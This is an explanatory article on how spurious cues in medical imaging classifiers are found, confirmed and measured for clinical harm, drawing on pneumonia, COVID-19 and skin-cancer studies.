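# What happens after interpretability finds a spurious cue in a deployed model

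## What a spurious cue is and how one comes to light

A spurious cue, also called a shortcut, is a feature of a model's input that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no valid bearing on it. Medical images contain many potential spurious cues because a scan carries traces of the hospital, the scanner and the patient's circumstances, which often correlate with disease. Researchers have found many such cues with interpretability methods, which identify what a model's output depends on, and others by simply testing models in new places.

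One of the most retold examples comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They then tested it on new X-rays from both systems and on X-rays from a third, the Indiana University Network for Patient Care.

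In the training data, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Most Mount Sinai films came from portable machines, which technicians bring to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Once the researchers pooled the two hospitals' films, the hospital a film came from was a strong predictor of its label.

They measured the detector's performance by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random non-case (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The detector reached 0.931 on new films from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana films.

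The first figure is odd, though, because the same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's films alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, so it did better on the mixture than on either part. The reason is that Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases, and the NIH about 80% of the films without pneumonia. If we pair a random film with pneumonia and a random film without it, there is about a 73% chance that the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. A program that ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film gets all of those pairs right without using any information about the lungs. If it guesses at random on pairs from the same hospital, which are about a quarter of the total, its AUROC is roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues ranked the films by hospital alone and got 0.861.

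The researchers trained a separate network only to tell the hospitals apart, and it named the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of films from both. They then drew heatmaps, also called saliency maps, which colour the parts of an input by their estimated influence on the output. A bright spot appeared on the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field to mark the patient's left or right side. Each hospital used its own tokens. But covering them would have changed little, because on a sample of NIH films, about 36 of the 49 patches in the map were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

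Retellings tend to oversimplify this. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, write that the pneumonia detector based its predictions on hospital-specific markers rather than on the lungs. But the token heatmap came from the network that identified the hospital, and this does not prove that a disease detector uses the same information. Zech's blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* has better evidence on the markers because it shows heatmaps of actual disease detectors. In one, the suspicious patch of lung counted against pneumonia, while the word PORTABLE, the side markers and the edges of the film counted for it. The film still ranked at the 88th percentile for risk.

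Zech and colleagues showed the effect of the hospital most clearly in an experiment where they set the disease rates themselves. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and held the overall pneumonia rate at about 5%. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the detector scored 0.739 on new films from those hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on new films from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 on films from Indiana. The original drop from 0.931 to 0.815 is much harder to interpret, because Indiana's patients were all outpatients, curators had labelled its films by hand, and only 39 of those films showed pneumonia.

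### Cues, confounders, labels and measures

A confounder is a factor linked to both the input and the outcome, and it makes a spurious cue predictive. In the pneumonia case, the confounder is the hospital, because it affects how the film looks and its mix of patients affects the odds of pneumonia. The token is only a cue. Many papers call the cue itself a "confounder", but Steinmann and colleagues (2024) advise against this in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. They also reserve "shortcut" for a cue that a model relies on, since a model may not use a spurious correlation that exists in the data.

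Under a task-based definition, a cue is spurious if it is irrelevant to solving the problem in the intended way. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) instead defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. The two definitions can classify the same cue differently, as when a model uses the fact that an X-ray is portable to predict pneumonia. Doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for patients too sick to leave their beds, so the cue may predict pneumonia at every hospital. But it doesn't help a doctor who ordered the X-ray to find out what is in the lungs, so it is spurious under the task-based definition. That definition seems better for medicine.

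A proxy label is a measurable stand-in for what the model should predict. It is a different kind of fault because it lies in the answer the model learns to give. Zech and colleagues had no confirmed diagnoses for their training films. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and at Mount Sinai it counted a film as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The detector therefore learned to predict what a radiologist would write rather than a diagnosis, which also requires the patient's symptoms.

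AUROC measures only how well the model ranks cases. Clinical use requires a threshold above which the model flags a case, and three other measures describe the model's performance at that threshold. The table gives all four measures for the detector trained on both hospitals.

| Measure | Meaning | New films from the training hospitals | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Chance that a random true case outscores a random non-case | 0.931 | 0.815 |
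| Sensitivity | Share of true cases that the model flags | 0.950 | 0.974 |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged | 0.706 | 0.230 |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged cases that are true cases | 0.279 | 0.013 |

Sensitivity barely changes because Zech and colleagues reset the threshold on each test set to catch at least 95% of cases. The drop in performance appears in the other two rows. In Indiana the detector caught 38 of the 39 cases and raised about 2,900 false alarms. A flagged patient there had a 1.3% chance of pneumonia, compared with 1.0% for any patient in the set. The rarity of pneumonia in Indiana explains part of the drop in positive predictive value, which falls with prevalence even when a model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

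### Three ways to find a cue

The usual test cannot reveal a spurious cue. Developers split their data at random into a training set and a test set, so any cue in the first is also in the second. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the shapes moved, because it had learned to sort them by position rather than shape.

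Sometimes a person can find a spurious cue by reading a model's rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate candidates, but a less accurate system that produced readable rules learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The team asked the doctors about the rule at its next meeting, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than others. Asthma fits the definition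 of a spurious cue only loosely, since it does bear on the risk, but the data showed its effect backwards because of the treatment these patients received. Reading the rules works only if somebody knows enough to find one strange, and most such rules look less strange than this one.

When a model is opaque, people usually rely instead on an explanation computed after the fact, most often a heatmap. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues used a method that divides an image classifier's output score among the pixels of a picture. The classifier recognised horses very well, but on some horse pictures most of the score came from the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. The researchers then ran what amounts to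 an insertion test, which compares a model's outputs on the same case with and without the suspected cue. Removing the tag sharply lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from car to horse.

The second step matters because a heatmap alone is weak evidence. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: a watermark mostly on the dogs, a watermark on half of each, and no watermark. They computed heatmaps for test pictures that carried the watermark. Five popular methods highlighted it in every condition, even for networks trained without it. Whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained at most 3% of the variation in how strongly the methods highlighted it. A horse classifier that ignored the tag might therefore have produced much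 the same heatmap. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found that adding heatmap information to a model's own confidence also gave almost no help in spotting its individual wrong answers. Some researchers now examine a model's internal activations instead. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) splits the activity inside a chest X-ray model into separate features and has an AI judge score each one, from 0 for real evidence of a collapsed lung to 10 for a clearly spurious cue such as a chest drain or the border of the image.

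Other cues come to light because a model does worse on data from a new place. Testing a model on data from places that supplied none of its training data is called external validation, and *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, found it in only 31% of studies. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed studies that had done it, covering 86 algorithms. More than 80% of the algorithms did worse on outside data, and 24% did substantially worse, according to AuntMinnie's report on the review, *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* Such a drop is a reason to look for a spurious cue, though finding one can take some work. Only by going through images by hand did Zech and colleagues learn that Mount Sinai's emergency department used a different make of scanner from its inpatient wards, and that its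 films were archived with inverted colours.

A model's performance can also fall at a new hospital because its old threshold no longer suits the patients there. Chapagai and colleagues moved a model from the NIH to Stanford and saw its sensitivity for fluid in the lungs drop from 0.424 to 0.008. Its AUROC stayed above 0.82, so it still ranked the patients well. Missing a real spurious cue is a worse error, and it can happen because a cue that exists at every hospital may cause no fall at all. One such cue is the chest drain, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites a detector of collapsed lungs that scored an AUROC of 0.940 on films with a drain and 0.770 on films without, so it worked best on patients who had already been diagnosed. It would still score well in external validation at a hospital with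 just as many drains.

### Deployed models and models in papers

Most of the famous examples of spurious cues come from models that never influenced real decisions, as a deployed model does. Zech and colleagues built their detector for a simulated screening task, the horse classifier was made to be scored on a public benchmark, and the COVID-19 X-ray models that researchers audited in 2021 were research models. The wolf detector that relied on snow in the background, which Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023) retell in *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence*, a review for radiologists, was not deployed either. Nobody was using these models, so nothing had to be withdrawn. These cases are good evidence that networks pick up spurious cues, but they don't show what a hospital or a manufacturer does on learning of one.

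The asthma rule comes closer. The project was heading for a clinical trial, and the team dropped the neural networks before any patient was exposed to them, in favour of logistic regression, a simpler method whose weights a person can read and change. The finding did cause this decision, but indirectly. Nobody had seen the asthma rule inside the neural networks, but the team assumed the networks had learned it too. Caruana and colleagues write that the team could have fixed that one problem, but it worried about other patterns of the same kind that it had no way to see.

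Regulatory clearance does not mean that a model is in use. Banerjee and colleagues counted more than 520 algorithms cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, but noted that adoption in clinics still lagged. The cases that can show how people respond to a spurious cue in a deployed model are fewer and less clear-cut. They include a marketed skin-cancer classifier in which surgical ink could cause errors, and a hospital sepsis alert that used a doctor's own order for antibiotics as an input.

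Whoever is responsible for such a model has first to establish that it really uses the cue, and then how much harm follows. After that the possible responses are:

- do nothing, whether by decision or because nobody takes charge;
- warn users, for instance to keep the cue out of the picture;
- restrict the model to the sites, patients or images where the cue does not mislead it;
- repair it, by changing the data, the training or the model itself, and check that the repair holds;
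- replace it with another model;
- withdraw it;
- regulate, which means reporting the finding to an authority that can change the rules for later models as well.

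## Confirming that the model uses the cue

A marker on an X-ray can predict the label in the data, and a network can encode information about the marker, without the marker affecting the network's answers. To confirm that a model uses a spurious cue, investigators have to show that the cue affects its answers.

### From suspicion to proof

The first suspicion of a spurious cue usually comes from a heatmap or a feature inside the model, but neither proves that the model uses the cue. *RoentMod* (2025), which presents a tool for making realistic edits to chest X-rays, cites studies in which heatmaps barely changed after researchers randomised the model's weights. Such heatmaps reflect edges and other patterns in the image more than anything the model learned. An internal feature shows that the network contains information about the cue, but that information may never affect the output.

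An insertion test is much stronger evidence. The patient is the same with and without the cue, so the disease can't explain a difference in the output, provided that the tester changes nothing else. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measure this difference with a "spurious score" in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They start with images that lack the cue and that the model does not put in the class associated with it. They then add the cue and measure the share of images that the model moves into that class. For their experiments, a score above 0.85 meant that a model relied on the cue and a score below 0.1 meant that it did not, but a real model could easily score in between.

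Pasting anything into an X-ray disturbs it, so the tester needs a control, such as an irrelevant patch of the same size. Some cues are hard to paste. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test a dataset for one kind of cue at a time. In COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 chest X-rays, these networks could distinguish positive from negative films by sharpness and by contrast, but they found no such cues in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A tester can sharpen a film, but that also changes how the lungs look. The finding doesn't show whether any particular model uses these cues.

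When nobody can edit the cue cleanly, investigators can instead compare real cases that have it with similar cases that don't. The most informative cases are those in which the cue suggests the wrong answer. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, takes such cases and checks whether the model gives the label the cue suggests more often on them than on examples without the cue. For a detector of collapsed lungs, this would mean comparing false alarm rates between films with a chest drain but no collapse and films with neither. *SpurLens* (2025) makes a similar comparison for language models that accept images, and measures how much better they recognise an object when the suspected cue is also in the picture.

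Subgroup comparisons use more realistic inputs than tests that paste in the cue, but the groups can differ in other ways. For example, patients with drains tend to be sicker than patients without, and matching on age or severity removes only recorded differences.

External validation also can't show whether the model uses the cue, because accuracy can fall at a new site for other reasons and can hold steady even when the model does use it. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarised heatmaps over a whole dataset and found reliance on a shortcut that had minimal effect on accuracy.

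### The audit of COVID-19 detectors

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021) describes an audit that used nearly all of these steps. In 2020 many research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues noticed that many of these groups had taken positive films from one source and negative films from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, even a trivial one, would then separate the two classes perfectly.

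They built two datasets. Dataset I imitated the published work, with 408 positive films gathered from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative films from the NIH. Dataset II was meant to be cleaner, since all of its films came from the Valencia region of Spain. It had 1,596 positive films from several hospitals and 96,270 negative films from one. Their main model was DenseNet-121, a standard image network that several of the published detectors also used. DeGrave's thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), gives a fuller account and reports the same pattern in nine other designs, including COVID-Net, which was built specifically for the task.

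| Training data | AUROC on new films from the same sources | AUROC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The auditors write that the network trained on Dataset I lost half of its predictive performance. This is right if we count from 0.5, the score for guessing, because the network's margin above that score fell from 0.49 to 0.26. The auditors were surprised that using Spanish films for both classes did not help.

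A fall like this can have causes other than a spurious cue, and the auditors tested some of them. Simpler networks did no better on outside films. The two datasets might also have defined the disease differently, because films printed in papers tend to show obvious COVID-19, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the gap remained when the auditors relabelled the Spanish films, counting a film as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

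They then used heatmaps to look for the cues. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows that authors had drawn on published films, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. Earlier teams had also drawn heatmaps and noticed nothing wrong, but they had typically reported only one to three. COVID-Net's developers had published three. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) makes the same criticism of the field as a whole, saying that most heatmap analyses still examine one image at a time and assume that a person could see the cue.

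The auditors also trained a pair of networks to redraw films, one turning positive films into negative ones and the other doing the reverse, until another network could not tell the redrawn films from real ones. Each redrawn film had to be convertible back into the original, which discourages needless changes. The pair altered the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. These changes show how the two sets of films differ, not what a detector uses, so the auditors fed the redrawn films to the detectors, which reliably gave the opposite answer. This shows that the detectors used something the pair had changed, but because the lungs and markers changed together, it can't show which of them mattered.

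For that they needed insertion tests. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative film, and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The detector's output was in log odds, which are easier to read as probabilities:

- On the negative film, the marker from the positive film raised the estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost 50%. Only four of the random patches raised it more.
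- On the positive film, the marker from the negative film lowered the probability from 99.995% to 98.8%. No random patch lowered it as much.
- On a negative film, moving the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tend to be in positive films, raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to 0.8%.

All three effects are far larger than expected by chance, but none would have changed the diagnosis at a 50% threshold, although the first came very close. A cue can have a large effect on a model's score without changing its decision, so a test should report the effect on each. The auditors repeated the marker and shoulder edits on a random sample of films, and DeGrave reports that the effects held across the dataset.

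These detectors probably did not harm many patients. In a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave said it was safe to assume that their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent". Doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test, and he thought hospitals would avoid a relatively untested system for fear of liability. There was evidence that several hospitals had deployed COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

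The auditors also had to rebuild the detectors they tested. DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that researchers tend to publish instructions for making a model instead of the trained model, and that training involves randomness, so the same instructions can produce many different networks. The audit is therefore strong evidence about a way of building detectors but weaker evidence about any one detector. Auditors of a deployed model should test the exact version in use.

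### Encoding a factor is not using it

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They argue, in part, that some shortcuts probably worked in both datasets and so raised even the outside scores. One may be patient sex, since more men than women were positive in both. When they retrained their networks to predict sex, or the direction in which the X-ray beam had passed through the patient, the AUROC was about 0.95 or higher even on outside films. This shows that the networks could easily have learned to detect sex and that it would have helped them, but not that they used it. The evidence here is much weaker than for the markers.

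A network encodes a factor if someone can recover that factor from its internal activity. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues trained networks to detect effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, on the NIH's chest X-rays. They froze each network and trained a simple predictor to estimate the patient's age from the network's second-to-last layer. The predictor was off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the mean age and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age. So the effusion networks had encoded some information about age, although they weren't trained to predict it.

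The networks' error rates also changed by roughly 11 to 22% per decade of life. The two findings may not be connected. Age is harder to judge than a hospital marker because older people get some diseases more often, so a network might use age properly, badly or not at all.

Shortcut testing separates these possibilities by changing how strongly the network encodes age. Brown and colleagues added a second output that predicts age, and used its training signal to strengthen the age information in the shared layers or, with the sign reversed, to erase it. They trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 settings, and measured each one's error in predicting age, AUROC for effusion and unevenness across ages. If unevenness rises and falls with the encoding, the networks are using age as a shortcut. Changing the encoding should have no systematic effect if it is incidental.

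They ran the test on the original data and on two altered versions, in which they dropped some patients to widen or remove the age gap between those with and without effusion. They also ran it for acne on a network that classifies skin conditions. A negative correlation in the table means that networks with less age information were fairer.

| Task and data | Gap in mean age between cases and non-cases | Correlation of age-reading error with unevenness | p-value |
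|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, gap widened | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, gap removed | about 0 | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

On the original data, the networks used age as a weak shortcut. Encoding more age information than usual did not noticeably improve their detection of effusion, while encoding less made them slightly fairer and slightly less accurate.

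The best evidence that encoding age is not the same as using it comes from comparing networks that encoded age about equally well, with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of life among networks trained on the balanced data and by 47% among those trained on the data with the widened gap, which could not have been detected by measuring only the encoding.

Brown and colleagues report no clear shortcut for acne, even though the network encoded age strongly and worked worse for older patients. This does not rule out a shortcut, because the acne result of −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut for effusion. The two results fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold, but they may not be very different. The test also gave a clear positive for race in a detector of enlarged hearts, where some of the altered networks were fairer than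 the original and just as accurate.

Shortcut testing detects whether a way of training produces a shortcut, but it does not measure how large the effect is in one finished model. It also requires the patients' recorded ages and the ability to retrain the model many times, so a manufacturer could do it but a hospital that had bought the model generally could not.

### Cues that nobody suspected

To run an insertion test, investigators must already suspect a particular cue. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations can reveal one. They trained networks on images in which they had planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background as a cue. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays and naming dog breeds. For comparison, they trained normal networks, and they used the spurious score to confirm that the first group relied on the cues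 and the normal networks ignored them. They tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, scores of how much a network depends on user-defined concepts, and rankings of the training images that most influenced an answer.

The heatmaps did fairly well when the tester already knew about the tag and used images that contained it. On the hand X-rays, they scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical. But maps from networks that ignored the tag also scored 0.46 to 0.61, so false alarms were likely. For the blurred background, the heatmaps were unreliable even when the tester knew what to look for.

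To imitate a tester who doesn't know about the cue, the researchers compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network on images without the cue. They concluded that a tester would not have detected the problem from the maps. The maps did differ on the hand X-rays, where three of the four heatmap methods gave similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own scale. But an engineer with one suspect network has no normal version to compare it with, and a map of an image without a tag can't highlight the tag.

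They also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. Some were warned about possible spurious cues. For classifiers that relied on a cue, the median rating was 4 without explanations. Among people who had not been warned, it fell to 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made them warier but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned and saw the concept scores. The experiment did not involve doctors or medical decisions, but there is no obvious reason to expect better results in a busy clinic.

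Later work is somewhat more hopeful. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a common way to compare explanation methods on unknown cues, and argued that some may be effective. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, includes a small demonstration in which every training picture of a car, and no picture of a cat, had a white square in one corner. The resulting network scored 98.0% on test pictures with the square and 63.0% on pictures without it. Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, put its brightest point in that corner on 92% of the pictures without the square, probably because the network had learned to treat an empty corner as evidence for "cat". A network trained without the square never produced a false alarm, unlike the networks that Clark and colleagues trained without a predictive watermark. But the demonstration covered only one very simple cue in a choice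 between two classes.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) is a better test of the unknown case. Its method finds sounds that recur in the explanations of many recordings and describes them in words. The researchers planted five spurious sounds, and the classifiers learned to rely on four. The method clearly identified three of these, described the fourth (wind) only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms on classifiers that had learned no shortcut. These results partly revise the pessimistic result from 2022, at least for sounds that are easy to name. They are less encouraging for cues like blur or scanner contrast, which have no location and which a person might not notice.

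### What counts as enough evidence

A reasonable standard for a deployed model is an insertion test on the version in use, at the clinic's decision threshold, with a control edit and cases that resemble the clinic's patients. The results should include both the shift in score and the share of decisions that change. A few striking examples aren't enough because, as Janizek told the Allen School, "Problems only become clear once you look at many images." If nobody can edit the cue, the next best evidence is a subgroup comparison in which the cue points to the wrong answer. Shortcut testing can strengthen that evidence if the manufacturer cooperates.

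A negative result calls for more caution than a positive one. DeGrave reports that retraining on films with the text markers cropped out did not improve performance on outside data. The swaps had already shown that the markers mattered, but this result alone would have suggested that they never had. The auditors' explanation is that the films contained many redundant shortcuts, so a network without one could learn another.

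The standard of evidence should also depend on the action being considered. Asking staff to keep a marker out of the picture takes little effort, and a heatmap with a handful of successful insertion tests is enough to justify it. Retraining or withdrawing a model that helps patients has serious consequences if the suspicion is wrong, so it calls for the full test unless the possible harm is severe and immediate. Much less evidence is needed before deployment. The pneumonia team of the 1990s could reasonably drop its neural networks on an unchecked assumption, because the project would have lost only some accuracy if the suspicion had been mistaken.

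## Estimating how much harm the cue does in use

An insertion test shows how much a cue changes a model's decisions on the test cases. To estimate the harm in a clinic, we also need to know how many patients there have the cue and which of them get wrong answers. The best data come from two studies of Moleanalyzer pro, a skin-cancer classifier that the German company FotoFinder Systems sells in Europe. A doctor photographs a mole through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifying lens that rests on the skin, and a neural network estimates the probability that the mole is a melanoma.

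### Ink and scale bars on the same moles

Before cutting out a suspicious mole, surgeons often mark the skin around it with a violet dye. Dermatologists in Heidelberg measured the effect of these marks in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). They photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, with and without ink from a surgical marker. They also cropped the ink out by hand to make a third set of images. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

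| Images | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Sensitivity | Benign moles flagged (of 107) | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 95.7% | 17 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 100% | 58 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 100% | 3 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

Ink raised the network's melanoma scores, so the network flagged 41 more benign moles. The AUROC fell much less than the specificity, probably because ink raised the scores of melanomas too and left the ranking of the moles mostly intact. If every photograph had ink on it, a higher threshold would undo much of the damage. In a real clinic only some photographs have ink, so a benign mole with ink can score higher than a melanoma without it.

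The dermatologists explained that the melanomas in the training photographs may have been marked with ink more often than the benign moles. Their heatmaps linked the blue markings to the false alarms. They advised keeping skin markings out of any picture meant for a neural network.

The cropped images scored better than the unmarked ones, so cropping did more than restore the specificity. The study had no cropped photographs of unmarked moles, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from removing the ink and how much from removing everything else around the mole. Cropping is a promising repair, but the unmarked photographs are the better baseline for measuring the ink's effect.

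The same group then tested scale bars, the small rulers that many imaging systems add to a picture so that doctors can measure the mole. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added six bars from different manufacturers to images of 130 moles, again 23 melanomas and 107 benign, for a total of 910 images including the control set. Without a bar, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 87.9%, so it flagged 13 of the benign moles.

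Four of the six bars cut the specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, so the classifier flagged at least 60 of the 107 benign moles, and with the worst bar it flagged all of them. Sensitivity stayed between 87% and 95.7%. Two of the bars also significantly lowered the AUROC, one of them to 0.520, which is so close to guessing that no change of threshold could have made the classifier useful on images with that bar. Winkler and colleagues recommend avoiding scale bars in images for such a network unless someone has taken specific measures against their effects.

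The other two bars did not significantly change specificity, so a clinic can't assume that a result for one bar applies to its own. It should test the bar its camera adds, on the software version it uses. The network in the ink study was trained on more than 120,000 images and the one in the scale-bar study on more than 150,000, and their results on clean pictures differed.

Neither study gives a precise estimate of how often the classifier misses melanomas. Each set contained only 23, so detecting one more or one fewer changes the sensitivity by 4.3 percentage points. The classifier detected all 23 in the marked photographs, but the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity was 85.7% to 100%.

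### From specificity to false alarms

The fall in specificity is the extra chance of a false alarm for a benign case that has the cue. To turn it into a number of patients, we multiply it by the number of such cases:

**extra false alarms = benign cases × share of them carrying the cue × fall in specificity**

Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 moles, of which 900 are benign, and 20% of the benign ones have ink around them. The 900 and the 20% are assumptions, not figures from the ink study. Without any ink, the classifier would wrongly flag 15.9% of the benign moles, or about 143. Ink lowers the specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%, a fall of 38.3 percentage points, so it would add 900 × 0.2 × 0.383, or about 69, false alarms.

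The total number of false alarms rises from about 143 to 212. If we also apply the study's sensitivities to the 100 melanomas, the positive predictive value falls from about 40% to 31%. All the extra false alarms occur among the 180 patients who have a benign mole with ink around it. Their chance of a false alarm rises from 16% to 54%, while the chance for the other 720 patients with benign moles stays the same.

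The next table shows how the estimate changes when we vary one assumption at a time. The last two rows replace ink with scale bars, one using the mildest of the four harmful scale bars and the other the worst.

| Change to the example | Benign cases | Share with the cue | Fall in specificity | Extra false alarms per 1,000 moles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 20% | 0.383 | 69 |
| Fewer benign moles | 858 | 20% | 0.383 | 66 |
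| Ink is rare | 900 | 1.5% | 0.383 | 5 |
| Ink is common | 900 | 50% | 0.383 | 172 |
| Mildest harmful scale bar | 900 | 20% | 0.440 | 79 |
| Worst scale bar | 900 | 20% | 0.879 | 158 |

The figure of 858 comes from *Past and present of computer-assisted dermoscopic diagnosis* (Sies, Winkler and colleagues, 2020), which used the same product on 1,981 skin lesions from 435 patients. Of those lesions, 1,700 (86%) were benign. So 900 in 1,000 is a reasonable guess for a specialist clinic, and a somewhat different number wouldn't change the answer much.

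The baseline specificity matters more. In that larger study it was 95.3%, so the classifier would wrongly flag only about 42 of 900 benign moles. If ink caused the same 0.383 fall in specificity there, the 69 extra false alarms would more than double the total, whereas in the worked example they add about half. A clinic should therefore report the extra alarms as a number of patients as well as a percentage increase.

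The share of cases with the cue is the weakest assumption, because it depends on local habits. For *DermArtifactDB* (Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026), computer programs and expert reviewers labelled the visible artifacts in three public collections of dermatoscope images. Rulers appeared in 20.3% of the 19,000 images from one international collection but in none of the 200 from a Portuguese hospital. Only 3 of those 200 had ink, which gives the 1.5% in the table. Research collections may not resemble a clinic's daily work, and the labels count even a trace of ink at the edge of the picture, which may have little effect on a classifier. A clinic can get a better estimate by checking a few hundred of its own photographs.

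The estimate of false alarms should use the share of benign moles that carry ink. Doctors tend to mark the moles that worry them, so melanomas probably carry ink more often than benign moles do. If so, the share among all moles would overstate the false alarms.

The fall in specificity is uncertain too. The study's 95% confidence interval for specificity with ink runs from 36.7% to 55.2%. Holding specificity without ink at 84.1% gives between 52 and 85 extra false alarms instead of 69. The true range is somewhat wider because the 84.1% is also an estimate.

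The same formula estimates missed cases if we replace benign cases with true cases and specificity with sensitivity. For ink, it gives no extra missed melanomas because the measured sensitivity rose. But the study could easily have failed to detect a small fall. If sensitivity actually fell by 5 percentage points, and 20 of the 100 melanomas had ink, the clinic would miss one more melanoma per 1,000 moles. Whether that is worse than 69 false alarms depends on the consequences, since a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary operation and a scar, while a missed melanoma can be fatal.

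Not all of these classifier errors affect the patient. A doctor who looks at an obviously harmless mole may ignore the alarm. The Heidelberg group ran the classifier on images and didn't measure what doctors did with its answers, so the formula estimates how many patients were exposed to a wrong answer, not how many were harmed by it.

### When the average hides the harm

The formula counts the harm to patients who have the cue, but a spurious cue can also harm patients who lack it. A model that relies on the cue may do badly when it is missing, and an insertion test won't detect this, because its baseline is the same model on images without the cue. Chest drains mark patients already under treatment, so most of the danger is to patients without a drain.

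The scores that Pedersen and colleagues cite for collapsed lungs with and without a drain come from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). The scores are for a detector that Zech had trained on the NIH's chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the detector's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded which collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain.

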